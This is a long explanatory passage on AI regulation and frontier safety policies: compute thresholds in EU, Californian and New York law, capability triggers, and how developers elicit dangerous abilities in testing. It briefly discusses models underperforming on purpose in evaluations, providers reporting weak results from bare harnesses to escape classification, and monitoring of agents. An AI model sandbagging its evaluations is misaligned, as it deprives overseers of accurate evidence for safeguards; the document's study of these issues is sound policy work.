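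A provider can contest the classification by submitting arguments with its notification. It must show that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk even though it meets the requirement. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the class. Article 52 lets the provider dispute whether the model poses a systemic risk, not whether it meets the requirement, but Technology's Legal Edge reports that under the Commission's guidelines the provider can use evidence about the model's capabilities. For example, a company that had wasted most of a huge training run on poor data could present results showing that its model was far behind the leading ones.

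The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya lists, include the number of parameters, the training data, the amount of computing used, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. They also include test results and the tools available to the model, so a harness can affect whether a model is designated. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider.

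### A higher line in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. The 10,000 chips in the example above would need about 290 days to reach that threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore falls under the European presumption but outside the Californian law. California also counts the operations used for later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications.

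SB 53 has no capability test, so a developer can't avoid its duties by showing that a model performs badly. The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. That condition selects companies that can afford the work, regardless of what their models can do.

New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models whose training took both more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing. It also covered models made from them by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, if the distillation took more than $5 million of computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that added the $500 million revenue test and brought the act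 close to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

The distillation rule addressed a weakness in any compute threshold, which is that a small model can acquire much of a large one's ability with a fraction of the computing. The European count partly addresses this by including the computing used to generate synthetic training data. The kind of data matters too. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations but used 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Its drafters evidently thought that training on such data could make a model worth monitoring at a thousandth of the computing.

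### The computing that comes after training

The European count covers computing used to improve a model "prior to deployment", and the American ones cover only training and modification. None includes the computing used to run the model, although this can greatly change the results. MAKER, for example, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi by having GPT-4.1 mini answer repeatedly and vote on each move, which took extra computing but added nothing to the model's training total.

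Lexis+ reports growing doubt that the computing used in the first stage of training is the best proxy for capability. It lists OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's Large 2 among the models that the research institute Epoch AI places above the European threshold. All three date from 2024, and o1 was an early example of a model that performs better when it reasons for longer before answering.

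The 10²⁵ threshold also no longer singles out "the most advanced" models, because a leading company can reach it within days. At the speeds assumed above, the 100,000 or more processors that OpenAI used to train Astra would pass 10²⁵ operations in about three days and 10²⁶ in a month.

These are good reasons to raise or supplement the threshold, but weaker reasons to abandon it. It only has to separate models that deserve scrutiny from those that probably don't. Extra computing during use generally builds on what training has produced, and MAKER still needed people to supply the strategy. The more serious difficulty is that a provider reports its training total before anyone knows what harnesses users will build. A model just below the threshold may therefore become much more useful, or more dangerous, while its legal status stays the same.

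In the same collection of studies, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests measuring capability more directly. The method applies principal components analysis to many models' scores on a varied set of benchmarks. This technique finds the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models, and a model's position on those combinations is used as the measure of its general capability.

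This approach uses latent-trait measurement for a legal purpose, and it would detect a small model that did unexpectedly well. But someone would still have to decide whether to enter Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 62.7% or 99.9%.

### Who runs the test, and what do they want it to show?

The main advantage of using performance as a trigger is that people can inspect it. OpenAI could challenge Sol's official ARC-AGI-3 score because its researchers could examine the attempts and rerun the games with different settings. Critics have nothing comparable to examine in a training total, which may be exact and still be a poor guide to what the model can do.

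But scores depend on who does the testing, and the same company may want opposite results under different triggers. OpenAI stood to gain from a high score under the AGI clause, while a provider that wants to escape the European classification stands to gain from a low one. That provider could test its model in a bare harness and truthfully report the result. A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, so a regulator who accepts one also has to ask how hard the tester tried. The EU's code of practice sets expectations for that effort.

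One safeguard is to have someone other than the provider run the test. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself if a provider's documentation is insufficient or the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert. It can demand access through the provider's interface or access to the source code. A provider that reports a suspiciously poor result therefore risks the Commission retesting the model with a better harness.

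The United States has gone further towards official testing, though with less at stake. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Secret tests are hard to game by training for them, but they are also hard to dispute, because a developer that can't see the tasks or the harness can't show that the test was unfair. Participation is currently voluntary, so this matters less than it would if a bad result could block a release.

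Capacity doesn't disappear when someone changes the harness, so a law based on it is harder to evade by picking convenient test conditions. Courts are also used to assessing capacity. If a driver injures a surgeon who is on a year's unpaid leave, a court can compensate her for lost earning capacity even though she was earning nothing at the time. It uses her training, her record and what similar surgeons make to infer what she could have earned. That inference is reasonably safe because there are many similar surgeons. Experts have much less evidence for inferring Astra's capacity, because there is only one Astra and its successor may be a different sort of system.

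### Writing the conditions into the trigger

The parties could avoid some of this by naming the conditions in the trigger itself. *The Relativity of AGI* recommends specifying the tasks, how often each comes up, the method of judging and the budget. To make a trigger, one would add the harness, the required reliability, a tester and a deadline. The AGI clause might then have read like this:

*The trigger occurs when a system that OpenAI sells, using only features available to every customer and costing no more than a human professional, completes at least 80% of 200 work tasks to a professional standard without human help. The panel will choose the tasks, keep them secret and publish its result within 60 days.*

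This clause would have avoided most of the panel's difficulties with Astra. Retained reasoning and compaction would count because every customer can use them. A harness that engineers built for the test would not count, which is roughly the rule Chollet adopted for ARC-AGI-3. The cost limit would settle Microsoft's objection about expense. Either company could check whether the panel had followed the clause, even if the two disagreed about what intelligence is.

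A system can pass a precise threshold by luck, however. One that would succeed on 77% of all such tasks should fail, but it has about an 18% chance of getting at least 160 of these 200 right. If OpenAI could submit three slightly different versions, its chance of passing at least once would rise to about 44%. With 2,000 tasks, the chance for a single version would fall below one in a thousand, but professionals would have to prepare and judge ten times as much work. Limiting the number of attempts would be cheaper.

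A precise trigger can also miss what the parties cared about. OpenAI could delay the trigger by withholding its best harness from customers, or bring it forward by training heavily on the kinds of task the panel was likely to choose. The task list would become outdated as jobs changed. And if the contract still used the word "AGI", people would quote the result as a discovery about machine intelligence, when it was only the outcome two companies had agreed to pay for.

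Those drawbacks are usually tolerable in a contract, because the parties mostly care about results, can specify the product they are paying for, and can renegotiate when the terms go out of date, as OpenAI and Microsoft repeatedly did. Named conditions work much less well in a law on dangerous capabilities, because people who might misuse a model won't keep to the harness in the statute. The European arrangement is better suited to that problem. It starts from a figure that needs no test, requires the provider to produce the evidence for an exception, and lets the Commission include a model that the figure has missed. It would work better still if providers claiming an exception had to report their model's best result across several harnesses, including any they sell, and the amount of computing used for each.

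## Should safety thresholds count abilities not yet demonstrated?

Like regulators, developers who test their own models for danger can't be sure what a low score means, because they may not have tried hard enough to get a higher one. Their safety policies are based on capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes as levels at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new protections. METR lists twelve companies with such policies. When a model crosses a threshold, its developer has to strengthen safeguards such as filters, monitoring and security against theft. A developer that waits for proof of an ability may release a dangerous model without these safeguards, but one that counts every ability a model might conceivably have would need them for everything it builds.

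### Acting before the proof

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still applied in September 2026, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turning them into working attacks, using tools but no human help.

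On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of tests on Astra, it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all software agents running on it.

OpenAI published the proof 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws. While working on these, Astra also found and used two undisclosed flaws. In tests led by experts, it took control of a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical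 threshold "with the right tools and access", and released it two days later with stronger safeguards.

That phrase describes a general ability that most customers can't use. OpenAI ran the benchmarks with a level of access it gives only to selected users, and it trained the public version to refuse many of the same requests. A safety threshold has to count the abilities masked by refusals and filters, because attackers will try to remove those safeguards.

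### How hard do the policies require testers to try?

Elicitation means using prompts, tools, training or extra computing to get a model to show what it can do. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate everything an attacker could get out of the model. Its policy calls for testers to use the most capable settings, the best harnesses available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, since attackers could. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and promises to reassess as techniques improve. It sets no numerical margin for what its testers may have missed. A model may also underperform on purpose, and the policy then calls for either a method that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate.

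Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated if somebody is likely to bring them out. The company's testers try to give the model suitable harnesses and computing power so that they can assess the systems people will probably build with it, as well as the model itself. The policy also sets alert thresholds, which should warn the company if a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between an alert threshold and the critical level is a safety buffer, but the policy doesn't give its size.

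Google DeepMind warns that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than it puts into testing them, so its tests should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research. The company doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than its own staff to speed up that research, so it may also judge a model by how much the model has helped them. This is sensible, because what the people with the strongest motive and the best tools have achieved with a model is good evidence of what it can do.

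The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the original 2023 policy specified using 1% of compute for elicitation and creating a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, the company replaced these figures with general requirements to match the effort it expected from adversaries and informally estimate how further research would improve the model. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation could not support a precise buffer.

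In its public log of the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) also admits to lapses in the first year. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as asking for a chain of thought or taking the best of several answers, though the company thought it was unlikely to have missed much. Tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, doesn't set a method of elicitation or a numerical margin. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, every three to six months it publishes a report in which it must argue from evidence about how dangerous its models are. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place. The current version separates what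 Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. This flexibility lets Anthropic use new methods at once, but outsiders can't hold it to any particular amount of effort.

### What the EU code asks

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires evaluators to use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and that matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will ordinarily use the model. Its examples of what evaluators might adjust include computing time, rate limits, harnesses, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

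Such details can change a result greatly. The institute found test reports that counted a success if any of five attempts succeeded. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time on one attempt will succeed at least once in five about 41% of the time. The 41% is more relevant than the 10% to someone who can check the answers, because they can keep trying.

A "state of the art" standard becomes more demanding as techniques improve, without anyone amending the code, but experts can disagree about what the state of the art is. The code deals with this partly by requiring outside evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, reports that a provider may go without outside evaluators if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified one.

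The European Commission applies the code's safety chapter only to providers of the most advanced models. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the code is optional even for them, because they may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties are binding. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit the code and California's law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of those practices.

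### How much can testers miss?

The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test finds in a model and what more effort would find. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published results for techniques applied after a model's main training: teaching it to use tools, improving its prompts, adding harnesses, choosing among several answers, and training it on specially generated data. Since each technique was tested on its own benchmark, they converted the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. A technique has a gain of 10 if it makes a model perform as well as one trained with ten times the computing.

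Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures help explain why a sixfold buffer was hard to defend. If the buffer meant that a model could be trained with six times the compute before becoming dangerous, a single technique with a gain of 20 would have used up the whole margin on the tasks it helped with. However, each gain was measured on the benchmarks where the technique had been tried, so it may not carry over to dangerous tasks, and we can't assume that the gains from several techniques multiply.

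*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a 2025 paper by Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, measured how much an attacker with a small budget could improve an AI agent's hacking, an ability that safety policies cover. The agent solved hacking puzzles, and the attacker could let it make repeated attempts, revise its prompts or train it on its own successes. Eight hours on one advanced processor, which costs a few tens of dollars to rent, raised the agent's score by more than 40% relative to its starting score, without help from a stronger model or a human expert. A safety test that measured only the starting score would have missed this improvement, even though almost any criminal could afford it.

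The measurements from 2026 vary too much for any standard correction to cover them. A different harness raised Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 by up to 80 points, whereas one long-document harness left GPT-5.6 Sol unable to solve problems it had often solved without a harness. Although neither result came from a test for dangerous abilities, they show that a tester who tries only one setup may be wrong by a few points or by nearly the whole scale, and cannot tell which from the score alone.

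### Weighing a missed danger against a false alarm

A developer that can't measure the gap between a model's underlying competence and its observed performance still has to decide whether to add safeguards. Waiting for proof is usually hard to justify, because a missed danger could kill many people, while a false alarm mostly wastes money and causes delay and annoyance.

Let *p* be the chance that a model has a dangerous ability, *M* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *F* the cost of imposing them if it doesn't. Safeguards are worth having when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

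*p* > *F*/(*M* + *F*).

If a missed danger does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should act once the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. The threshold rises to about 17% if a missed danger does five times as much harm, and falls to about 1% if it does 100 times as much.

With a 5% threshold for adding safeguards, whether a clean test result is enough to skip them depends on how reliably the tests detect the ability. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model has the ability. Their tests would detect it 70% of the time if it were there, and would never report it by mistake. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.80), or 7%. That is still above 5%, so the developer should add the safeguards even though nobody has seen the ability. If better elicitation raised the detection rate to 90%, a clean result would lower the chance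 to 2.4%, and the developer could do without them. In this example, the tests have to detect the ability at least about 80% of the time for a clean result to bring the chance below 5%.

A developer that tests its model half-heartedly should need more safeguards than one that tests well. A rule that counts only demonstrated abilities would require fewer safeguards from that developer, because a model demonstrates less when its developer puts less effort into testing.

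OpenAI reasoned this way in August, when it tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out the danger. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026. It had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling out this ability was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk, even though its policy required one only if the model had crossed the threshold.

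False alarms still have drawbacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company had also paused some training for two weeks. It warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems. Those interruptions can themselves reduce safety, because a flaw that a defender doesn't find stays open to attackers. For hacking, then, *M* may be a smaller multiple of *F* than it is for biological weapons.

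The formula also leaves out the harm done by false alarms. A developer that acts whenever the chance is just over 5% will be wrong about 20 times in 21. If it announces a danger each time, people will stop listening. It would do better to report the probability and the reasons for it.

### How much help should count?

Attackers will use whatever help they can get, so *p* has to cover what they could do with the model, including things that no tester tried. But if the model can be given any amount of help, every model crosses every threshold. A chemist could dictate a recipe for a poison to the weakest chatbot and ask it to correct the spelling. The chatbot would count as having produced the recipe with help, although it added nothing to the danger.

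Part of the solution is to subtract what people could have done without the model. All three companies do this, with different baselines. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks how much more harm people with low to medium resources could do than in a world without generative AI. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and compares what it could do using the model with what it could do using only the best AI models of 2023. The dictating chemist would not count under any of these rules, because he already had the recipe.

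How much help to expect depends on who the threshold is about, not on the baseline. A harness that anybody can download should count when the concern is novices, but one that takes ten specialists a year to build should count only when the concern is a government or a well-funded group. Even then, it should count only for what it adds to the specialists' own abilities.

A safety tester has no reason to care whether a model came up with a plan itself, unlike someone who asks whether it could find a duplicate invoice without help. If a criminal can supply the plan and the model can carry it out, the danger is the same as if the model had thought of it.

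The right safety margin also depends on how long people will have to find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. While a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can retest it when a new technique appears and then tighten the safeguards. OpenAI reconsiders its assessments when it adds significant features or lets customers fine-tune a model. But a developer can't recall weights once it publishes them, so it has to allow for techniques that may appear years later. It therefore needs a much larger margin than a developer that keeps its weights private.

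### Thresholds that wait for an effect

A developer could avoid guessing about hidden abilities by waiting until a model had visibly changed something. All three policies partly do this for AI that speeds up AI research, where they describe the threshold both as an ability and as an effect:

| Policy | What a model can do | What happens in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost | AI progress doubles in pace, or the company expects it to, plausibly because of automated research |
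| OpenAI (Critical level) | Work as a research scientist at a superhuman level | A generation of improvement takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | Use of the model substantially accelerates AI progress |

OpenAI calls a model's ability to speed up research a leading indicator and the actual speedup a lagging one. The lagging indicator produces fewer false alarms, since few people would dispute that models can speed up research once they have done so. But by then research is already accelerating, and the policy requires the company to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

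An effect can also depend on factors unrelated to the model. In July 2026 Anthropic considered a case in which AI tools made research dramatically faster while something else, such as a shortage of computing, slowed it down, so that overall progress looked steady. Anthropic decided that this would not cross its threshold, which is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. That suits the threshold's purpose, but two equally capable models could fall on different sides of it because one arrived during a shortage.

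### A trial with 153 novices

The best argument for giving more weight to effects comes from biology. Language models do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, which is one reason to think they could help an amateur make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether that knowledge helped people do laboratory work.

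The researchers registered their plan in advance, then randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. From June to August 2025, both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

In the group with AI, four of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. None of the individual tasks showed a significant difference either. A developer who had inferred from the written tests that these models would turn novices into competent virologists would have been wrong. The models had the knowledge, but the person still had to do the work by hand, so a policy has to assess the person and the model together.

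With so few people finishing in either group, though, the trial could have missed a sizeable benefit. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also probably got further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

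The interval includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that AI at least doubled the success rate. Doubling a novice's success on one laboratory task falls far short of enabling a catastrophe, so this is not a 13% chance of danger. But anyone who accepts the argument from unequal errors can't treat "no significant difference" as proof of safety, because the usual standard of significance is designed to limit false alarms, and here missing a danger is the worse mistake.

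The trial's results will also go out of date, because it tested models from mid-2025 and much stronger ones have come out since. Its participants were beginners, and people more skilled at questioning a model might have got more out of it. Repeating the trial for every new model would be slow, as this one took a summer in the laboratory and several more months to publish. Developers will therefore have to keep relying on quicker tests, and use occasional trials to find out how far those tests exaggerate.

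### Claude Mythos 5.2 and sudden jumps

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It treated Claude Opus 5.5, released before Mythos 5.2, as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns help for people with a basic technical background. This is compatible with the results of Hong and colleagues, since Opus 5.5 is a later model and Anthropic can take precautions without being certain.

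A model reaches Anthropic's higher threshold if it can replace the expertise whose scarcity now keeps people from developing new weapons. It would have to let a well-funded team do work that otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. In November 2026, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached this threshold.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. His doubt is reasonable, because a safety buffer gives warning only if ability grows gradually enough for some model to land inside the buffer before another lands beyond it. Anthropic's 2024 case for going without a measured buffer relied on abilities improving fairly smoothly with scale, though the company acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions later. A new harness or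 training method could also cause a jump in ability after testing, with no new model to prompt another round of tests.

Astra is the closest thing to a test of this worry. OpenAI had rated its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level in cybersecurity, and Astra reached Critical. The tests detected the change within days and well before the release, early enough to protect the public. But they gave no advance warning, because Astra was already in use inside the company when OpenAI realised the model might need the safeguards its policy requires during development.
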